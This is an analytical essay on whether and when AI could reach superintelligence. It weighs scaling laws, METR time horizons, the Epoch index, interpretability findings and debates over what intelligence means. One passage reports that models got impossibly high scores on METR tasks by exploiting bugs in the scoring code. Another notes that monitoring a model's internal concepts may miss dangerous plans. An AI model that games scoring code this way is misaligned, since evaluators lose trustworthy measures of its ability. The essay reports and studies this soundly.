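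The important difference between the steam engine and the atomic bomb is whether partial success is visible. A slightly improved engine raises slightly more water, so an engineer knows to keep the change, but a bomb with half the necessary uranium-235 doesn't explode at all. Training resembles Smeaton's work on steam engines as long as small changes to the weights produce measurable changes in the score. It would fail to produce superintelligence if that required an ability that didn't improve the score until it was nearly complete. Nobody has identified such an ability, though that doesn't prove there is none.

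### Hattiangadi's argument and Häggström's reply

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, says that predictions of AI smarter than humans by 2030 rest on recursive self-improvement. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than us, because nobody knows how to do that: "If they did, they would have done that already." She concludes that the predictions are "completely baseless" and that there is no rational basis for concern. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) transcribes her argument from a video clip and then argues against it.

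Olle Häggström, who works at the same research institute in Stockholm, replied on 7 November that the argument proves too much. The only fact it uses about superhuman AI, he argued, is that such AI does not exist yet, which is true of every future technology. If people knew exactly how to build one, they would have built it already, so Hattiangadi's reasoning would let them ignore every future technology. Economists would have to stop forecasting growth, which depends mainly on new technology.

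Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of nuclear weapons. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was fully justified and the letter had no rational basis.

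He is right that the argument fails as she states it. Training exposes another flaw in it, because people can build a machine that does something well without being able to list the operations it performs. The makers of AlphaGo could not have written down how to play Go as well as their program did. A model might help produce a smarter successor by running a better training procedure, and neither the model nor its makers would need to list the successor's operations. People can also know how to build something before they have built it. Several years of industrial work separated Frisch and Peierls's calculation from the bomb.

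But the nuclear example does not support confident dates for superintelligence. By August 1939, chemists had split uranium atoms, and physicists had measured the neutrons released, which a chain reaction would need. In September 1933, Szilard had no such evidence and did not know of an element that would work. He had good reason to take the possibility seriously, but predicting a bomb within twelve years would have been a guess, even though it would have come true.

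Häggström notices that Hattiangadi's conclusion is ambiguous. She might mean that the probability of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is insignificant, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. Neither follows from her premises. Her argument still supports a more modest demand, that anyone who names a date must offer more than the thought that machines might improve themselves. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport complains that AI companies use self-improvement to avoid admitting that "we have no idea how to create such machines". In an article on interest.co.nz, Agar and Whatley describe a related mistake they call the "horizon bias". People who don't know what advances a technology would take can easily imagine that it is feasible because they cannot see the difficulties.

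The remedy is to look at evidence about the particular technology. For arguments that something merely might happen, Hansson's *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011) recommends first looking for equally speculative arguments that point the other way, and then assessing them scientifically. For recursive self-improvement, some of the evidence concerns AI's present role in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, describes agents that write and edit entire files of code.

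Sceptics can also study the process without knowing what a smarter machine would look like inside. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses how long AI takes to get from one improvement to the next. Suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into two years, and growth could head towards infinity at a fixed date. If every round takes at least a month, at most 24 fit into those two years, so growth might still be very fast but could not become infinite. The paper concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could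 change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

Hattiangadi (2025) raises a separate objection that training does not answer, arguing in *Artificial General Intelligence* that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. She expects developers to create an "ersatz-AGI", a machine that mimics intelligent behaviour but lacks the capacities that make up human intelligence, above all the capacity for moral action. This may be correct, but a company that replaced its researchers with an ersatz-AGI would still get the research. Her prediction also gives people a reason to worry about such machines, since they could be highly capable yet unable to act morally. *Studies of artificial general intelligence*, the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's description of her current research project, leaves open whether fear of AI is alarmist or whether it would be naive to ignore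 the danger.

### Not knowing where training stops working

If Kokotajlo is right that engineers can succeed without knowing why their method works, they also will not know when it will stop working.

Steam engines had a limit on their efficiency that Smeaton could not have calculated. In the modern form of Carnot's theory, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, where T_hot and T_cold are the absolute temperatures at which the engine takes in and gives off heat. With steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Before Carnot published his theory in 1824, an engineer who had improved his engine every year for a decade could not know how much more it could be improved.

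Canning failed for a different reason. In the 1840s Stephan Goldner won contracts to supply canned meat to the Royal Navy, and in 1852 naval inspectors found that much of it had rotted. The usual explanation is that he had switched to bigger cans without heating them long enough to cook the meat in the middle. Goldner knew that the method had worked in smaller cans, but he didn't know that heat worked by killing microbes, which would have given him a reason to check the middle.

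AI developers who train a larger model can extrapolate from smaller ones, and may do so accurately for years, but they are relying on the method having worked before. In the attempt to learn squaring with the form wx, for example, the error falls more and more slowly as it approaches 0.8. An observer who saw only the errors could not tell whether the model had reached its limit or needed a smaller step size. With two examples and one weight, the observer can find out by inspecting the model, but this is much harder with billions of weights.

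Kokotajlo does not claim to know that training will lead to superintelligence. He told Douthat that the path will not be "a smooth, straight line" and that developers will meet obstacles. Critics who are sure that training is about to fail can't know that either, because nobody has a theory that would reveal a limit. Häggström argues that relying on trial and error is itself dangerous, because inventors have usually been able to learn from a crash or an explosion, but a superintelligence with the wrong values might leave nobody to try again.

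### What researchers can explain

By 2026 interpretability researchers could explain some of what trained models do. According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic had already traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned lines of poetry and reasoned through hidden intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) described a more general method, applied to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

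A language model processes each piece of text through a series of layers. Between layers, its state is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which of these states correspond to things that the model is ready to talk about. They calculated how a small change in the state at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later. This is a slope, like the one used in training, except that it measures the effect of changing a passing state instead of a weight. They then averaged the result over a thousand pieces of text, to separate a general readiness to mention something from the accidents of one sentence. In simplified form:

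J = average of (change in the final layer's state ÷ change in this layer's state)

J is a large table of numbers, and each layer has its own. When the researchers multiply a layer's state by its table and read the result as they would read the model's final state, they get a ranked list of words. For example, when they asked Claude to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which Claude never wrote.

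They could also alter these hidden concepts. While Claude was reading a passage in Spanish, they replaced the internal concept "Spanish" with "French". When asked about the passage, Claude said the language was French and gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When they suppressed the concepts more widely, Claude could still write fluently, but its more complex reasoning suffered. Claude seems to handle routine language separately and to use a small shared store of concepts for more flexible thinking.

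This is similar to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run unconsciously and a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody put this division into the model, and says that it appeared during training because it is useful for flexible planning. If this explanation is right, it is a good example of what Kokotajlo meant, since training produced a structure that the model's designers had not specified and discovered only afterwards. Brain science was useful here too, though for understanding the model rather than building it.

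Gurnee and colleagues were studying their own company's models, so outside checks matter. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the central results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the external commentary, he accepts that the store of concepts exists but doubts some of the detailed claims about it. He expects the method to miss important things and to produce false positives.

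The explanation is also far from complete. Dehaene and colleagues point out that the store accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of the word lists, and found those from roughly the first third of the layers mostly unreadable. They cannot predict whether a given task will use the store and do not know how concepts get into it. They also warn that monitoring the store is not enough to catch every dangerous plan, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

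The biggest gap for forecasting is in what is known about how a model's store of concepts develops. Gurnee and colleagues mainly examined large, fully trained models. They do not know when in training the store appears, whether it forms gradually or suddenly, or how it changes as models get larger. Until someone answers questions like these, forecasters have to predict what the next model will be able to do mainly from how well the previous ones performed.

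## What the measured trends show

Forecasters can predict the next model from trends in how well earlier models predict text, how long a task they can finish, how they score on tests, and how much of an AI company's own research they do. All of these have improved quickly, but it is hard to know how much we can learn about superintelligence from each one.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula to the results:

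L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training text. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

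Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With α at 0.34, ten times the parameters divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, which leaves 46% of it. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, for which the formula gives:

L = 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

With ten times the parameters, the loss falls to 1.891. With ten times the text as well, it falls to 1.814. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to N × D, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation. This halves the avoidable part of the error, which is everything above E.

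A loss of 1.937 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven, as a geometric average, and a loss of 1.814 means about one in six. The formula predicts this improvement, but it doesn't predict whether a model with the lower loss can prove a theorem or manage a laboratory. Researchers have to test the model to find that out.

Even predictions of error have limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. The constants are also uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's data from a chart and refitted the formula in 2024, they got about 1.82 for E instead of 1.69. The original fit predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model above, which is lower than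 a model of any size could reach under the new fit.

How fast developers move along the curve depends on what Genewein and colleagues call effective compute. They estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better methods do the same job with a third of the computation. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that pace a hundredfold increase takes two years, so on Hoffmann's figures the avoidable error would halve every two years. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how this growth will affect abilities. Progress will be steady and fairly slow if each equal gain in ability requires ten times the computation, but explosive if ability grows in proportion to computation.

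### Time horizons

METR, the organisation that investigated Anthropic, measures how models perform on tasks closer to ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first has people with relevant expertise do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

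p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% point. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and k is 1. Its chance of success is 80% on a task that takes a person 15 minutes and 20% on one that takes four hours. The time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since a model may take three minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

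The time horizons METR measures have risen steeply. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, GPT-5 about three and a half hours that August, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, which would matter more to an employer who needs work to be right most of the time, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 70 minutes.

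The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

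METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, which is its own line of work, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

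Cheating complicates the measurement further. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models sometimes got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the problem. The measured horizon therefore depends on whether METR counts these attempts as successes or failures. Neither choice is obviously correct, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

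### From half a day to a month

A common way to use the series is to ask when models will be able to do a month of human work, or about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to double 3.8 times:

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

The date then depends on how long a doubling takes. METR originally estimated about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Its revised series in January 2026 gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and several later estimates are close to four months. The table counts from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

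| Doubling time | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | May 2028 |

The starting point matters as much as the rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take 20 months to reach a month of work from a true starting point of 5 hours, but only about five months from 66 hours. For 80% success, the starting point is 70 minutes, and reaching a month of work would take about 29 months, until July 2028. These estimates use the same model and method but differ by up to two years.

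Past extrapolations have a mixed record too. Applying METR's seven-month doubling time to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have predicted a horizon of a little over three hours a year later. That forecast would have correctly predicted continued growth but underestimated its speed, since the measured value was 12 hours, with a confidence interval starting at 5.

### Test tasks and real work

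In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own contacts. He also lists differences between the tasks and real work, most of which METR had already acknowledged. For example, a computer can score every task automatically, and the model rarely has to deal with anyone else or face consequences for a mistake.

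Errors in timing how long tasks take people affect forecasts less than they seem to. If METR's testers took twice as long as ordinary professionals on every task, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A predicted date would move by one doubling time, or a few months. The trend itself would change only if the bias differed between short and long tasks.

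The objection about unrealistic tasks is more serious, because realism could affect how fast models improve as well as how good they are. In July 2025 METR looked at nine tests in areas including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found that horizons were growing at rates broadly similar to those in software. This suggests that the trend isn't peculiar to programming, but it is weak evidence about office work that nobody can score automatically.

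The best evidence of how well AI agents do real research comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. These are large gains for seven months, but the agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, long after METR had credited a publicly available model with a time horizon of 12 hours.

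If a typical task takes 2.8 hours in OpenAI's shorter band and 5.7 hours in its longer one, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. On this rough calculation, performance on real work may be improving nearly as fast as test scores, but from a much lower level. On the same assumptions, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes, although those figures lie well outside the bands OpenAI measured and deserve little weight.

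The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons than METR's chart, and that OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He does not accuse the forecasters of bad faith, since they built their models before such data existed. He has little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures in the same detail.

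OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents got better, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. OpenAI's success rates would understate the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

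### The Epoch index and FrontierMath

A single test soon becomes too easy for new models, so long-term comparisons need some way of joining tests together. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has an ability c and each test has a difficulty d, and that the model's score is roughly:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

The constant s measures how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, using results from many models and many tests. This lets Epoch compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they were given.

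Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. According to the Russian article, Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The meaning of a point is less clear. If a model scores 50% on a test with s = 0.1, a model ten points higher would score 73%, and one twenty points higher would score 88%. Each ten points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 because the formula is built that way. Nobody has found how many points a model would need to run a company, so even years of straight-line growth in the index might not show how close models were to doing so.

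Epoch also gave six models real tasks from its own staff (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index. The index probably ranks these two correctly as the best of the six, but Epoch could not have predicted from it that they would fall short.

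Epoch AI compared several curves, from a straight line to an exponential, and found that progress had accelerated on three measures. These mostly concern programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have accelerated. One of the curves allows for a jump when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If that invention caused much of the acceleration, the faster rate may not last, because developers can only introduce it once.

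A single test can abruptly stop being useful, as the hardest section of FrontierMath did. Epoch launched that section, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the section saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

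Someone extrapolating from the early scores would probably have expected this to take years. But once a score approaches 100%, the test can't measure further progress, and the people who write new tests choose how hard to make them. It is also unclear whether a high score on any test amounts to intelligence, a question the ARC-AGI puzzles raise more directly.

### AI doing AI research

Forecasters follow the automation of AI research most closely because the other trends may steepen if AI can take it over. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may have misjudged the work of similar models. Claude may also have taken on the easy tasks first. The share could reach 100% in another year, or rise to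 60% and stay there for a decade while people do the work that is hardest to hand over.

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is partly based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's overall judgement is a doubling, but only for well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

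METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that the other candidates, a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough, might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. That leaves AI as the remaining explanation. On the simplest reading of METR's 80% estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI raises that to 2 times.

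The case rests heavily on models that outsiders have never seen. thezvi observes that with only the public models, a sceptic could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Three unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain, but nobody else can repeat the analysis without access to them. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

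In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This could be true even though progress only doubled. If 55% of the time between one model and the next goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the rest on waiting for computers to finish experiments, the whole process would take about half as long.

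But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. The tools are much better now, so the 19% is out of date, but there is no reason to think people's self-assessment has improved as much. METR (2026) said in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR calls the new answers hard to interpret and treats them more cautiously than the test scores.

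*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) used two case studies to test whether agents can do research from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers is a very small sample, and both developers have released stronger models since. The original authors also knew their own findings, which may have made them hard to please. Still, the result matches what METR found when it asked models to design tests, which is that the agents could carry out research but somebody else had to judge it.

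OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. In OpenAI's figures for October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. According to the Russian article, researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage said they had developed ideas jointly with an agent. One of them thought he was still better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but was not at all sure this would last.

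These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can double the speed of research by doing the laborious parts while people decide what to do. The two sets of findings imply different outcomes only if judgement turns out to be a bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in methods, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and is not confident. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

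### How far a trend can carry a forecast

None of these trends comes with a theory that explains its slope, but they can still be useful for forecasting. Sailors predicted tides from tables long before Newton explained them. Similarly, a forecaster who has watched time horizons double every few months has good reason to expect another doubling, provided that money, computing power and methods keep growing as they have been. Extrapolating much further than that is risky.

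A curve with a ceiling shows why. Many kinds of growth start out exponential and then level off in an S-shape, and Genewein and colleagues expect that of most real systems. In the simplest version, the growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. Suppose a horizon doubles every four months at first. When it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, so the doubling time is about 4.4 months. No one could see that change in measurements as noisy as METR's. But the horizon could then double at most 3.3 more times, fewer than the 3.8 doublings needed for the extrapolation from half a day to a month.

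The calculation shows that a good fit to past data gives little warning of a limit. It is not evidence that a ceiling exists at that level, since the same data would look equally smooth if the ceiling were a million times higher. Forecasters also have no record of success to rely on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, points out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to judge its methods.

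Several things could slow the trends. Companies might stop increasing their spending on computation 2.5-fold each year, either because investors lose patience or electricity runs short. Developers might run short of good training text, though Genewein and colleagues think models could partly make up for this by learning from their own interactions. The gains from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics may not carry over to work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review regards this as the central question about METR's chart.

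Progress could also speed up. A new method might improve AI's ability to learn on the job as much as reasoning models improved its mathematics, and if AI is now causing most of Anthropic's acceleration, each better model could help produce the next one sooner. A forecast that extended the pre-2025 rate would already have underestimated progress.

Companies and governments can change the rate too. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Forecasters can't predict which side will prevail from data on past models.

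## Whether test scores measure intelligence

A critic can accept the numbers in those trends and still question what they measure. Scientists have no agreed theory of intelligence, so rising scores might reflect intelligence, practice at tests, or something nobody has named. AI researchers often skip this question. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers who see a model do well on mathematics problems usually conclude that it can reason mathematically.

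Measurement is possible without a theory of what is being measured. People used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists worked out what temperature is. They could check thermometers against one another and against fixed points such as melting ice. But thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the fixed points, and a mercury thermometer is useless below about −39°C, where the mercury freezes. People who test AI without a theory of intelligence can similarly compare tests with one another and with real work, but they have little basis for interpreting scores outside the range where they have made the comparison.

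### What makes a test valid

Suppose a school tests arithmetic with word problems, and a pupil who has just arrived from abroad gets most of them wrong. She may be excellent at arithmetic but poor at English. If she gets the same score a week later, the test is reliable (it gives consistent results), but it still doesn't measure her arithmetic. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

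For this pupil, the test lacks construct validity, because it doesn't measure the trait (or "construct") that the school says it measures. Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they look for indirect evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds. The word problems should cover all the important parts of arithmetic. Scores should rise and fall with those on other arithmetic tests, and much less closely with those on reading tests. They should also predict something outside the classroom, such as whether the pupil can give the right change in a shop.

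Bean and colleagues checked how often the makers of AI tests provide such evidence, with 29 experts reviewing 445 language-model tests from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. Some reused questions from human exams, which can mislead. If an exam bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger ones. The review covers papers up to 2024, before METR introduced its time horizons, so it is better evidence about the field's habits than about the measures forecasters now prefer.

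### When the test-taker is a language model

A test that works well for people can still fail for a language model. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) warns that scores can lose their meaning outside it. To compare people with models, a tester needs what psychologists call measurement invariance:

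P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, model)

A person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any given score. The school's word problems break this rule because a fluent English speaker would score higher than the new pupil even if the two were equally good at arithmetic.

A model can break it by having seen the questions and answers in its training text, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model could solve half the questions unaided but has memorised the answers to 40% of them. Its expected score is:

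0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

A person of the same ability who had never seen the test would score 50%. Kearns also cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores, though someone who knew how to do the sum would hardly notice the change.

Test scores can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a special format, so a model that has solved the problem may lose marks for formatting.

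A human exam relies on abilities that it doesn't test. Law examiners don't check whether candidates can remember yesterday's meeting or notice that a client is upset, because nearly everyone capable of passing can do both. A model might pass the exam and then forget the client between conversations. Its score could accurately measure its legal knowledge and still be a bad guide to whether it could do a lawyer's job.

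### Pinker, Aaronson and the idea of general intelligence

A deeper objection, from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that there may be no single thing to measure. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an early version of Pinker's argument and a reply. Pinker called AI researchers' concept of general intelligence meaningless and preferred to define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expected "better and better gadgets" instead of a superintelligence.

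Pinker accepted that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a number called g. He compared g to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity but doesn't explain how a car moves.

However, a system might need only a modest set of mechanisms to pursue many goals. Reading, for example, is useful to a lawyer, a cook and an engineer. Pinker also asked why anyone would care whether the best driving system was a good babysitter. Since then, developers have built single models that translate, write software and prove theorems, which counts against his expectation of separate gadgets.

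Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and noted that Einstein's remedy for war was a world government. He added that raw speed hardly helps with a search in which the possibilities grow exponentially. For example, if the number of possible theories doubles with each extra bit needed to write one down, a machine a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

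Aaronson objected that his imaginary Einstein would not search blindly, because it would have Einstein's talent for ignoring hopeless theories and a thousand times as long to use it. He was right, but the example shows only that something could deserve to be called superintelligent. As Aaronson said, a person could consistently believe that AI research had made no progress toward such a thing.

### Alexander's answer in 2026

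The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined and explained why in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

Pinker kept his main argument. In a passage Alexander quotes, he complains that people treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" and extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

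Alexander replied in September on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that "GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3." He thinks this is true in the ordinary sense of "intelligent", and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6 in the same sense. He says such models will at some point exceed human intelligence, and that his argument "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

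He also brings up Pinker's record. In 2022 Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but added that even if the mistakes disappeared, it would not show that the models were approaching AGI. Larger models did stop making them, which is a reason to trust Pinker's predictions about models less, but his argument about the concept of intelligence did not depend on that prediction.

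Alexander answers attacks on the concept of intelligence itself by citing a spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017). It argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and every object is big in some ways and small in others. Alexander observes that it can be hard to say whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

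The joke points to a way of defining superintelligence without a single scale. Let aᵢ be an AI system's score on task i, and hᵢ the score of the best human expert. The system is superintelligent if:

aᵢ is far greater than hᵢ for virtually every intellectual task i

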